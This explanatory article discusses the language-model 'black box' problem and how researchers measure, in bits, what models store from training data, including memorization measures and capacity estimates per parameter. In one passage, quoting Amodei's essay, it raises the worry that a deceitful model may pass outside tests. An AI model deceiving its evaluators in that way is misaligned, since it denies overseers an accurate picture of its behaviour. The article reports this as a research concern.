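# Measuring what language models store as an answer to the black-box problem

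## Why language models are called black boxes, and the case for measuring what they store

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some words, it computes how probable every possible next word is, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use those probabilities to build their answers one word or piece of a word at a time. People often call such a model a black box, an engineering term for a device whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. The name is odd in one respect, because anyone who has the model's file can read everything in it. But the file contains billions of numbers, and nobody can fully explain why they lead to one answer rather than another.

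One response to the black-box problem is to measure how much a model stores about its training text. Researchers have estimated this in bits, the unit of information used in information theory, which the mathematician Claude Shannon founded in 1948. Knowing the size of a model's contents would seem to make the model less mysterious. How much less depends on exactly what the researchers measured, and on which of several complaints people have in mind when they call a model a black box.

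### Tokens, parameters and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a law-review article about what models retain of copyrighted works, uses the example prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", which breaks off in the middle of a name. Given this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta has released for download, assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and one token has by far the highest. That token is added to the prompt, the model runs again on the longer text, and the process repeats. After several rounds, the output matches *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* word for word.

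The rule for picking a token is separate from the model. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt leads to the same text every time. Many systems instead draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so an unchanged model can give two different answers to the same question.

To compute the probabilities, the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which changes them a little. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, a layer has two main parts. The attention part updates each token's numbers using the numbers for earlier tokens, which is how "it" can take on some of the meaning of the noun it stands for. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part then works on each token's numbers separately. Most of this calculation is multiplication and addition. For example,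 a unit with the multipliers 0.5 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 1 computes 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 0.5.

The multipliers are the model's parameters, also called weights, and the results of the calculation are activations. A new prompt produces new activations but doesn't change the parameters, so whatever the model itself keeps from one conversation to the next is in its parameters.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), the number of parameters in a large model runs into the billions and sometimes the trillions, and nobody knows beforehand which values would work well. Researchers therefore start with random values, give the model snippets of text and have it predict the next word. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and this process repeats trillions of times. Researchers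 call the size of the error the loss. Sean Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example "I like my coffee with cream and ___". The loss is small if the model puts most of its probability on the word that comes next in the training text, and large if it puts most of it on other words.

Martin Wattenberg, a language model researcher at Harvard, told Quanta that building language models resembles gardening. Someone can grow a tomato plant by watering and weeding it without learning how it works. The scale of language models makes them even harder to understand. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Henry Conklin describes how training on trillions of words, or tens of terabytes of data, produces a model on the order of gigabytes.

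### Bits and code lengths

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The less probable an event, the more information its occurrence carries, and the exact rule is −log2 *p* bits for an event of probability *p*. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/8 therefore costs −log2(1/8) = 3 bits. For a whole text the costs add up:

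code length = −log2 *p*(text) = the sum, over all tokens, of −log2 *p*(token given the earlier tokens)

The number of bits is the length of a message that could actually be sent. Suppose two people own identical copies of a model and one wants to send the other a text. The receiver's copy makes the same predictions as the sender's, so the sender has to transmit only the information that the predictions don't supply, and standard coding methods can do that in almost exactly the number of bits that the formula gives. After "The dog barked at the", a phrase from Lemley and Cooper, a model may well give "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". If the probabilities were, to use invented figures, 1/4, 1/64 and 1/1,024, sending the three words would take 2, 6 and 10 bits respectively.

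Text that a model has retained closely takes very few bits to encode. If the model gives each correct token of a passage a probability of 0.99, a hundred tokens take about 1.5 bits in total. A model with no preference among a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would need 17 bits for each token, or 1,700 for the passage. Some of this reduction comes from training on English in general and some from training on this particular passage. Separating the two is much of the difficulty in measuring storage.

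The training loss is the same quantity, averaged over tokens and usually expressed in a different logarithm base. Training therefore searches for parameters that give the training text a short code, which is why computer scientists describe it as compression. Lemley and Cooper accept that description as technically accurate, but add that lay readers may misunderstand it, because nobody has arranged a model's contents the way an MP3 or PDF file arranges its contents.

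### What people mean by "black box"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, contrasts language models with ordinary software. He borrows a phrase from Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built." A food-delivery app lets a customer leave a tip because a programmer wrote that function. But when a language model summarizes a financial document, nobody knows, at a precise level, why it chooses certain words, or why it sometimes makes a mistake although it is usually accurate.

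Amodei raises several worries in the essay. Developers cannot rule out harmful behaviour that they cannot predict. Testing a model from the outside is less helpful for detecting deceit, because a deceitful model may pass the test (he compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them). Nobody can list the dangerous knowledge a model has. Where the law requires lenders to explain their decisions, as with mortgages, they cannot use a model that nobody can explain. American Scientist's *Escaping AI's Magic Black Box* (2025) adds that people cannot repair a technology they do not understand.

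People who call language models black boxes do not always mean the same thing. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), an article on autobiographies generated with language models, describes the metaphor as performing "double duty", as both a diagnosis (we do not know how the thing works) and a political criticism (the public cannot scrutinize it). For the question of measurement, it helps to separate three situations.

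In the simplest sense, a model is a black box because the company keeps its weights secret, so outsiders can only send prompts and read replies. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of transparency about training data, counts open-weight models, whose makers disclose the architecture and parameters, as transparent and calls closed-weight models "black-boxesque". A commercial product usually also wraps the model in software that processes prompts and filters outputs, so a user may never see a text that the model could reproduce. The company can remedy this secrecy by publishing the weights or giving auditors access, though either may have a commercial cost.

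If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can read every parameter and record every activation for any prompt, but the weights are still unintelligible. Quanta compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron, and remarks that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation." Lemley and Cooper point out that one can show which ones and zeros make up an ordinary text file, but generally can't do the same with a model. They say this is because the people who build and train models typically do not know exactly what the models retain or where, not because companies are concealing what they know. Anthropic's interpretability team opens its *Transformer Circuits Thread* with the admission that "nobody really knows how they work internally."

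*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls deep learning "famously a black-box learning method" but observes that nothing about the learning process is hidden. An experimenter can record every weight, activation and loss value, which is more than researchers in most sciences can hope for. Simon, Kunin and colleagues see the obstacle as complexity rather than opacity.

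In the remaining, milder situation, researchers understand parts of the model but not the whole. Amodei's essay describes how this came about. When Anthropic's researchers looked at single neurons in language models, a few stood for recognizable words or concepts, but the great majority responded to an incoherent mixture of them. The researchers then used sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons that corresponded to cleaner concepts, which they call features. One feature stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. They found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, but Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, they had found about 3% of the model's concepts at best.

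The same researchers have traced some of the steps that connect features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" activates one for Austin. These steps explain the model's answer, but in 2025 Amodei counted only a small number of such circuits, found largely by hand, out of an expected total in the millions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes about the field in general that existing methods give only partial explanations, and that the processes they explain are simpler than the abilities that make the models interesting.

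So a model can be public and still be a black box in the sense that people can't understand how it works. Llama 3.1 70B's weights are public, for example, but the model is still mostly unintelligible.

### What transparency would consist of

Transparency should come in several kinds if opacity does. The most useful vocabulary here predates today's language models. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and set out three possible meanings of transparency, the opposite of "blackbox-ness".

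Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. It requires that a person be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation that leads to the prediction in a reasonable time. Lipton deliberately leaves "reasonable" vague, because human cognition is so limited that the ambiguity can span only several orders of magnitude. Language models are far too large to meet any version of this requirement. A model with seven billion parameters needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, so someone who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would take about 220 years to finish the first token. Any type of model can be too large to simulate, and Lipton argues that a deep enough decision tree or a long enough list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that some linguists and cognitive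 scientists have concluded that the field should turn away from ever larger models and build smaller ones that people can interpret.

A model is decomposable if each of its parts (each input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation, as when one branch of a decision tree covers "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against taking such explanations on trust, even in simple models. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or a weak immune system, so a reader would learn little about vaccines from that weight alone. The features in Claude 3 Sonnet are an attempt at decomposability that treats combinations of neurons as the parts, because the single neurons made no sense.

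Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution, even on new data. Lipton found no comparable guarantee for deep learning, whose methods worked without anyone understanding how. Ten years later, Simon and colleagues write that the field still trains its networks with methods discovered largely through trial and error, though they argue that a theory is emerging.

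Apart from all this stands the post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a prediction without showing how the model arrived at it. A diagnostic program might point a doctor to similar past cases. Lipton notes that people offer explanations of this kind for their own decisions all the time, and that human beings have none of the three kinds of transparency. (Whether that is a reason to ask less of machines is another matter.)

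### The argument from measurement

The case for measuring what a model stores can now take the form of a short argument.

1. What a model does with a given prompt depends on what training put into its parameters.
2. Researchers can measure that content.
3. A system whose content someone has measured is no longer opaque.

It would follow that measuring storage opens the black box.

A model's behaviour clearly depends on its parameters. With the random parameters it has before training, the same network produces gibberish. The prompt, the decoding rule and any filters around the model also shape what a user sees, but one can hold those fixed. Lemley and Cooper note that the extraction of *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B was deterministic on the hardware they used, meaning that the same prompt gave the same text. In that setting, only the prompt and the parameters determined the output.

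Lemley and Cooper also support the claim that researchers can measure what a model stores, and they argue that "store" is more than a figure of speech. They grant that a model does not keep its training data in separate, addressable places as a database does, but say that storage in the information-theoretic sense is still "a precise and measurable property of the model". Measuring it would be useful in copyright cases, because courts have begun to ask whether the weights themselves contain a copy of a protected work. Plaintiffs in more than one hundred pending lawsuits claim that generative AI infringes copyright. A German court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court reached the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion.

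The premise about opacity can be read in two ways. On the weak reading, measuring how much a model stores tells people something they didn't know about it, which is useful to anyone who wants to understand models. On the strong reading, counting the bits a model stores removes all or most of the reason for calling it a black box. The two readings are easy to confuse because "more transparent" can mean either slightly less opaque or fully transparent.

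Researchers who measure what models store have mostly made modest claims. The best-known figure comes from Morris and seven co-authors (2025), who estimate that GPT-type models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, roughly enough to pick one month out of twelve. In the abstract of the conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, they present the work as a way to estimate how much a model knows about a given piece of data and to separate memorization from generalization. They claim only that it improves understanding of memorization. Press coverage introduced the word "transparency". VentureBeat's *How much information do LLMs really memorize?* says the study "helps not only with model transparency" but also with compliance and privacy. That is the journalist's wording, and it makes only the weak form of the claim, since a study can help with transparency without supplying it.

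In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) call their measure of the information in a model's activations "our approach to interpretability". They recommend it because it covers an entire model at once, whereas other methods study single components. They do not say that it makes those methods unnecessary.

The strong form is a reconstruction from things that different people say separately, but much can be said for it. An engineer who knows the pressure, volume and temperature of a litre of gas can predict what it will do when heated without tracking its molecules, and wouldn't call the gas a black box. Perhaps a model's billions of parameters are like those molecules, and it was a mistake to demand that we understand each one. If so, the right response to a model too large to read is to find the few quantities that matter, and the amount of information the model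 stores is a natural candidate.

Simon and colleagues come closest to seriously defending this, though they stop well short of the strong form. They expect a "learning mechanics" that will describe neural networks through coarse aggregate statistics, as statistical mechanics describes matter. The theory should not aim to describe everything, they say, since a map as detailed as the world would be as large as the world. They also find the picture of learning as compression insightful, but want to know how the architecture and the training process carry the compression out. They write that such a theory works at too low a level to settle by itself what anything inside a model means. They leave those questions to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the causal steps inside a model, and compare the relationship between the two fields to that between physics and biology.

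Going further than that requires connecting a number of bits with the complaints that led people to call language models black boxes. Lipton's list of three kinds of transparency has no entry for size. A defender of the strong form could try to show that a total in bits gives a person some understanding of the whole model, its parts or its training, or could argue that knowing the total is a fourth kind of transparency.

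## How stored information is measured in bits

The information included in a total in bits determines what that total can explain. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much a model has retained from particular training texts, excluding what it has learned about text in general. Their method, which they presented as an oral paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from a textbook definition of a quantity that nobody can measure on a single model. They replace it with a second definition, but no program can compute that quantity, so they replace it with a third.

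### Two kinds of stored information

The textbook definition is mutual information. Suppose someone doesn't know what a training dataset contains, and write H(data) for their uncertainty in bits, which information theorists call entropy. Examining the trained model lowers the uncertainty to H(data | model), where the bar means "given". Mutual information is the size of the drop:

I(data; model) = H(data) − H(data | model)

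This total covers everything the model gives away about its data, general patterns included. To divide it, Morris and colleagues bring in the process that produced the data, and ask how much the model would reveal to someone who already knew that process:

unintended memorization = H(data | process) − H(data | process, model)

generalization = I(data; model) − unintended memorization

The abstract of *How much can language models memorize?* defines unintended memorization as the information a model contains about a specific dataset, and generalization as the information it contains about the true process that generated the data.

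An invented dataset shows how stored information divides into generalization and unintended memorization. A source picks one of eight prefixes at random, puts it on each of ten records, and fills the rest of every record with 20 random bits. The prefix accounts for 3 bits and the random parts of the records for 200, so H(data) is 203 bits. A model that has learned only the prefix holds 3 bits about the data, all of them generalization. If it has also stored one complete record, it holds 23 bits, and 20 of those are unintended memorization, because someone who knew the prefix would still learn 20 bits from the model. Only the 3 bits from the prefix would help predict an eleventh record from the same source.

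The word "unintended" is a little misleading, because a fact that appears in one training document and can't be inferred from the others counts as unintended memorization even when it is what a user wants to know.

### One model and one text

Entropy is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A researcher usually has one dataset and one trained model. Both are fixed and known, so their entropy is zero. To see how datasets and models vary together, the researcher would have to draw many datasets and train a model on each. Morris and colleagues wanted a measure that needs only the trained model and the text in question.

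They therefore switch to Kolmogorov complexity, which applies to single objects. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a short loop prints them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself. If the program can also read a file, such as a model's parameters, the shortest program may be shorter, and the number of bits saved is the information the file holds about the text. The definition of unintended memorization keeps the same form, with the lengths of shortest descriptions in place of entropies. Averaged over many texts from a source, these lengths and the entropies agree up to a constant that does not grow with the amount of data, so the new definition measures roughly what the old one did.

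No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. If one could, a short program could use it to go through all possible texts in order, stop at the first whose complexity exceeded a million bits, and print it. That short program would be a description of the text far shorter than a million bits, which contradicts the text's complexity being over a million bits.

What anyone can do is compress a text and see how short it gets. The result is an upper limit, since a better method might do more. Arithmetic coding turns a language model into a compressor of this kind:

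1. Take the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it among all possible first tokens, giving each a share equal to its probability.
2. Keep the share of the token that actually comes first, and divide that among the possible second tokens.
3. Continue to the end of the text, then send a number that lies inside the last interval.

A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the tokens. If the correct tokens had probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the final interval is 1/32 wide, and identifying it takes about 5 bits. The width equals the probability of the whole text, so the message comes within a bit or two of the code length. Researchers can therefore calculate the code length from the model's probabilities without running the coder.

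### The working formula

The estimate compares two people who want to encode the same text. One has only a reference model, which stands for knowledge of the general process. The other has the trained model as well, and uses whichever of the two does better:

unintended memorization of a text ≈ code length under the reference model − code length under whichever of the two models predicts the text better

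When the reference model predicts the text better, the two terms are equal and the estimate is zero. Without this rule, a text that the trained model found difficult would count as negative memorization. (Strictly, the sender needs one more bit to tell the receiver which model to use, and the formula ignores it.)

Stored information is simplest to measure on random data, because general knowledge doesn't help predict it and the baseline is therefore uniform guessing. Morris and colleagues made sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2^11, each token carries 11 bits and the sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704. Suppose a trained model gives each correct token a probability of 1/2. Encoding the sequence with the model's probabilities then takes 1 bit per token, or 64 bits, so the model stores 704 − 64 = 640 bits about the sequence.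 A model that stores most of the information in a text may still be unlikely to output it. If this model sampled tokens from its own probabilities, it would produce the whole sequence on average only once in 2^64 attempts.

With real text, the reference model can predict some of the text. If it needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 60, the estimate is 140 bits of unintended memorization. If the trained model needs 230 bits, the estimate is zero.

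Morris and colleagues also discuss a training example whose answer is the value of 2^100. The answer has 31 digits, and 31 random digits would take about 103 bits to encode. A model that can do the calculation might need almost none, so a correct reply doesn't have to come from memory. The likelihood formula discounts only what the chosen reference model can predict. If the reference model can also multiply, both code lengths are close to zero, and so is the measured memorization. But with a reference model that can't multiply, the formula counts about 103 bits as memorized even when the trained model works out the answer. The answer's Kolmogorov complexity is much lower than that, since a one-line program can print it.

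An experiment shows that data generated by a rule can be effectively random to a model that can't learn the rule. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave small language models further training on invented files about job applicants. Each applicant had a portal number, determined from details in the file by an unstated rule. When the rule was a small lookup table, the models learned it, and at the point where they predicted unseen data best, they had memorized almost nothing. They never learned any of the four harder rules, so they could reduce the loss further only by associating each number with an applicant's name and ID. After much longer training under one of these rules, the two larger models could give 15 to 20% of the training applicants' numbers without seeing the files.

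### From single texts to a dataset

Researchers would like to add up the bits for individual texts and get a figure for the whole dataset. Morris and colleagues prove that this gives a safe minimum, provided the process produces each text independently of the others:

sum over texts of unintended memorization ≤ unintended memorization of the dataset ≤ H(model)

A trained model reduces uncertainty about its whole dataset by at least the sum of its reductions for the individual texts. To someone who knows the process that generated the texts, one text reveals nothing about another, so the uncertainty about the dataset equals the sum of the uncertainties about its texts. Once that person sees the trained model, the texts may no longer be independent, and any dependence between them makes the uncertainty about the dataset smaller than the sum.

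Adding up the bits a model stores about each item can miss information about how the items are related. Suppose a model stores only the fact that two coin tosses came out the same. Each toss is still equally likely to be heads or tails, so the model stores zero bits about either toss alone. But it stores 1 bit about the pair, because only two of the four possible outcomes remain.

A model cannot hold more information about its data than it can hold in total, so the amount it stores must level off as the dataset grows. The estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter comes from measuring where it levels off.

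The independence condition is hard for web text to meet. If a hundred documents contain the same passage and a model has stored it once, at 140 bits, adding up the documents gives 14,000 bits, which is no longer a lower bound on what the model has stored. Removing exact duplicates first prevents the worst overcounting, but quotations and paraphrases remain. The theorem also applies to entropies, whereas the code lengths that researchers add up in practice are only estimates.

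### Which model should serve as the reference

No one has an exact model of the process that produces human writing, so any measurement on real text needs a substitute. The choice of substitute can affect the result more than anything in the model being tested. The table uses invented figures for one passage of 64 tokens, which the trained model always encodes in 60 bits.

| Reference model | Its code length for the passage | Unintended memorization |
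|---|---|---|
| Uniform guessing among 2,048 tokens | 704 bits | 644 bits |
| A small language model | 200 bits | 140 bits |
| A larger model that learned from more text | 90 bits | 30 bits |
| A larger model that has also seen this passage | 40 bits | 0 bits |

If the reference is uniform guessing, learning that "of" often precedes "the" counts as memorization. In the last row, the reference model has also retained the passage, so the subtraction hides whatever the trained model has retained. For real text, Morris and colleagues use two kinds of reference, a model of the same size as the one they are testing and a stronger "oracle". The first measures what a model has stored about a text beyond what a model of its size would learn in general. Because the oracle is stronger, less of what the trained model has stored counts as memorization.

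According to Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, most memorization scores test whether a model gives a text more probability than some reference would, and the reference "decides what counts as memorization". The references they list include a fixed threshold, slightly altered copies of the text, an ordinary file compressor and a second language model. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, from work on getting models to output their training data. They write that a claim of memorization is always relative to "some baseline of predictability".

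The number is a comparison between two models, which doesn't make it arbitrary, but anyone who reports it ought to name both. Scoring texts that the trained model has never seen can also show whether a reference is good enough. The model cannot have memorized those texts, so if they score 130 bits, a training text that scores 140 is unremarkable. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues explain how unseen texts can score this high. A general-purpose reference captures grammar and common phrases but not the particular task that the trained model has learned, so a model that is merely good at its task appears to be memorizing.

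Cooper and colleagues turn the check into a statistical test. They apply one score to a candidate text and to *N* comparable texts that were not in the training data, and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of comparison texts that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1)

With 999 comparison texts and a limit of 1% on false alarms, at most nine of them may match or beat the candidate. Cooper and colleagues designed the test for the probability that a model outputs a text, but one could equally apply it to bits of unintended memorization. The result depends on how closely the comparison texts match the candidate. If they are about more recent events, for example, a model may predict them less well for reasons unrelated to memory.

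In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who have both learned a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed much of it from knowing German, so reciting it takes less memorization. To measure how much less, one would ideally compare each speaker with someone who has the same background but has never read the paragraph. That comparison is impossible for people, but researchers can make it for a language model by training a second model on the same data without the paragraph.

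### Training again without the text

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, made this comparison for whole documents:

counterfactual memorization of a text = average performance on it by models trained with it − average performance on it by models trained without it

The researchers measured performance as the share of tokens that a model predicted correctly. Chance differences between training runs outweigh the effect of one document, so comparing a single pair of models would not have been enough. Instead, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters for each of three datasets, giving every model a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Each document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, so the same 400 models could be used to measure the effect of every document.

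A news item typed in capital letters scored 0.65, meaning that models trained on it correctly predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that weren't. Stock-option notices that a website had generated from a template scored about 0.04. Among about 38,000 documents with near-duplicates in the dataset, the score fell as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. This makes sense for measuring whether one particular document made a difference, because a model trained without one copy will usually be trained on another. But a model might therefore recite a famous speech perfectly while every copy scores close to zero. Morris and colleagues' measure can give that speech a high score, provided that the reference model hasn't learned it.

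The two approaches are otherwise closely related. Morris and colleagues present counterfactual memorization as a special case of their framework, whereas Ustaomeroglu and colleagues describe that framework's measure as an approximation to counterfactual memorization that takes less computation. Both descriptions are reasonable. The two subtractions are nearly the same if performance means log probability and the reference is a model trained in the same way on similar data without the text. With any other reference, the result is an approximation, and it is hard to judge how good it is.

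Ustaomeroglu and colleagues reduce the number of models needed to two. They split a dataset at random into halves, train a model on each, and use each model as the reference for the other's half. For any one text, the difference between the models' log probabilities is a noisy estimate of its counterfactual memorization, though correct on average. They also prove that the average over all training texts equals the gap between a model's loss on unseen text and its loss on training text. Developers have tracked that gap for decades as a sign of overfitting. So when the reference is a matched model, the average adds little to what developers already knew, and the new information is in the scores of individual texts.

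For a large commercial model, even one extra training run may cost too much. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a small model 50 times to obtain counterfactual scores for 50 short passages. Their alternative uses only one model, which serves as its own reference. They take the probability of a passage's ending after its true beginning and divide it by the average probability of the same ending after other beginnings from the training data. "John Doe" is a likely ending for many sentences about crime, so a model can supply it without having memorized any of them. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.71 with the counterfactual scores. In the largest OPT and Llama models they tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that earlier methods had labelled as memorized had endings that were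 also likely after other beginnings.

Similar-sounding definitions of memorization can give opposite results. Ghosh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on strings from an artificial language and used two definitions to measure when it began to memorize three of them in the same training run. When the test was whether the loss had fallen below a fixed limit, the model began to memorize the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The order reversed when they compared the model with one that had never seen the string, because a model can learn most of a frequent string from its resemblance to others.

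### Errors in the estimate, and texts nobody thinks to test

Even with a well-chosen reference model, a code length is only an upper limit on the shortest description of a text. The formula subtracts one upper limit from another, so the estimate is too high if the reference model's code is longer than necessary, as with 2^100, and too low if the trained model's code is. For instance, a model might do poorly on a poem's opening lines without the title but recite the poem once it has seen the title. Putting the title first would then give a much shorter code from the same parameters. Cooper and colleagues treat a text that fails their test as undecided, because the model may still store it in a form the test didn't detect.

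For random data, the first term in the formula is almost certainly right, because fewer than one in a million sequences of 704 bits have a description more than 20 bits shorter. The estimate of 640 bits is therefore close to a true lower bound, and a better way of using the model could only raise it, to 704 at most.

Tiwari and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They point out that Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable in general, and doubt that a definition based on it can separate memorized text from common text in practice. The first point matters little because the working formula never computes Kolmogorov complexity. The second is stronger, since on real text the formula separates memorized text from common text only as well as the reference model does.

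The formula is also limited to measuring texts that somebody already has, and better compression would not change that. It cannot be used to list high-scoring texts from the parameters alone, and trying every possibility is hopeless, since even a vocabulary of 2,048 allows 2^704 sequences of 64 tokens. Tiwari and colleagues say that their own method audits known passages and doesn't discover unknown records, and the same is true of the bit estimate. A hospital that has trained a model on its files can go through them and measure how much the model holds about each patient. An outsider who has the model but not the files can test a guess about a particular patient, but cannot use the formula to find out who the patients are.

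## How many bits each parameter can hold

A model's capacity is the total at which its storage levels off, and it can be divided by the number of parameters to give bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues measured about 3.6. Other groups have measured 2, and even less than 1, so a figure means little without an explanation of how it was measured.

### Filling models with random tokens

For their main experiment, Morris and colleagues used their random sequences of 64 tokens, which carry 704 bits each. Knowing how the sequences were generated doesn't help predict them, so a model can't generalize from one to another. If it can encode a sequence in fewer than 704 bits, it must have stored information about that particular sequence. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the procedure and also scored 1,024 random sequences that their models had never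 seen. In every run, the models appeared to store less than a quarter of a bit per unseen sequence.

The models followed the design of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Morris and colleagues trained them on datasets of various sizes, for a million steps of 2,048 sequences each, and repeated the runs with five random seeds (a seed determines the starting parameters, among other things). Suppose a model with one million parameters can hold 3.6 million bits. It will store 1,000 sequences, or 704,000 bits, almost completely, and about 5,100 sequences will fill it. If the dataset has 20,000 sequences, or 14 million bits, the model still stores only about 3.6 million, an average of 180 bits per sequence. A graph of stored bits against dataset size therefore climbs to a plateau. In the experiment, the height of the plateau was roughly proportional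 to the number of parameters. Changing the sequence length or vocabulary size made little difference.

A computer can keep each parameter as a 16-bit or a 32-bit number. Models trained in 16-bit precision stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models trained in 32-bit precision stored 3.83. Individual models ranged from 2.86 to 4.23, so the second decimal place in these averages is not reliable. Doubling the file size raised capacity by about 9%. If the number of digits limited storage, the gain should have been far larger. Most of the digits in a 32-bit parameter evidently make the model's arithmetic more exact but don't let it store more data, so file size is a poor guide to how much a model has stored.

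A caption in the 2025 version of the paper gives the capacity of a model with 6.86 million parameters as 23.9 megabytes, but the unit should be megabits. The table of results gives 2.51 × 10^7 bits, which is 23.9 megabits (at 1,048,576 bits to the megabit), or about 3 megabytes. A capacity of 23.9 megabytes would mean 29 bits per parameter, nearly everything a 32-bit number can hold.

The plateau is also only a lower bound, because the same network might store more with parameters that training never found. To measure the effect of training length, Tan and colleagues took a 2.2-million-parameter model already trained on Wikipedia text and trained all its parameters on random sequences. It stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 3.62 after 64,000 and 3.95 after 256,000. The last doubling of training time added 2 to 4%, so the limit for this method is probably not far above 4 bits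 per parameter.

### Facts in place of random tokens

Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage on facts rather than random tokens. Each fact had the form (name, attribute, value), such as (Anya Forger, birthday, 10/2/1996). They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Together with the choice of pronoun, these details carry 47.6 bits per person. If the dataset uses ten million of the 160 million possible names, each name adds about 4 bits, for a total of roughly 516 million bits.

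The facts appeared in English sentences, with 50 wordings for each attribute. Allen-Zhu and Li scored only the tokens that convey a fact. They counted the name of a university, for example, but not the words leading up to it, such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members", which give no information about the person. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. After further training on questions, the models could also answer a question about someone's birthday, so they had learned more than fixed strings of words.

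Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the parameters of trained models to 8 bits and found no loss of capacity. A parameter with only 256 possible values can thus account for 2 bits of facts, which is consistent with Morris and colleagues gaining little from extra digits. Rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

### Why the figures differ

The figures of 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter measure different things, although *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), a paper on estimating the undisclosed sizes of models from the facts they can recall, describes 3.6 as a refinement of the earlier 2. A model has to do more to learn a biography than a random sequence, because it has to connect the name with the employer however the sentence is worded. It also has to learn the English sentences around the facts, which takes up parameters but adds no bits to Allen-Zhu and Li's count.

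Other text in the training data can matter far more. Models of the same size and design stored 20 times fewer bits of useful facts when seven of every eight training tokens were junk, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a capacity well below 2, at 0.785 bits per parameter, with a 95% interval of 0.766 to 0.825. Song and Ye needed the estimate to study when small models memorize arithmetic and when they learn the rule. Their two-layer models had only about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters and learned a random label for each random input of four tokens. Only the labels counted towards the total. Song and Ye also used strong weight decay, which keeps pulling the parameters towards zero, and dropout, which switches off a random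 fifth of certain activations at every step. Developers use both to discourage memorization, so a low result is expected. Song and Ye say that it is not an upper bound for the architecture.

Training also ended after at most 5,000 passes through the data. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, about 100,000 sequences would fill a model with 20 million parameters, and each sequence would appear about 20,000 times in a million steps.

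Estimates differ partly because researchers divide by different sets of parameters. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest one-layer transformer that could learn a set of random facts without error. Their largest set had 49,920 facts about 16,640 entities. Each fact picks one entity out of 16,640, which takes 14 bits, so the whole set holds about 700,000 bits. The smallest model that learned this set had 4,617 parameters in its attention and MLP parts. Dividing by only these parameters gives 152 bits per parameter, which is impossible because each is a 32-bit number.

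The missing parameters are in the embedding table, which contains the list of numbers that represents each token at the start of the model's calculation. Each entity had its own token, so the table made up 99% of the model. With the table included, the figure falls to about 2.2. Basareh and colleagues got between 2.04 and 2.19 for all six of their larger datasets.

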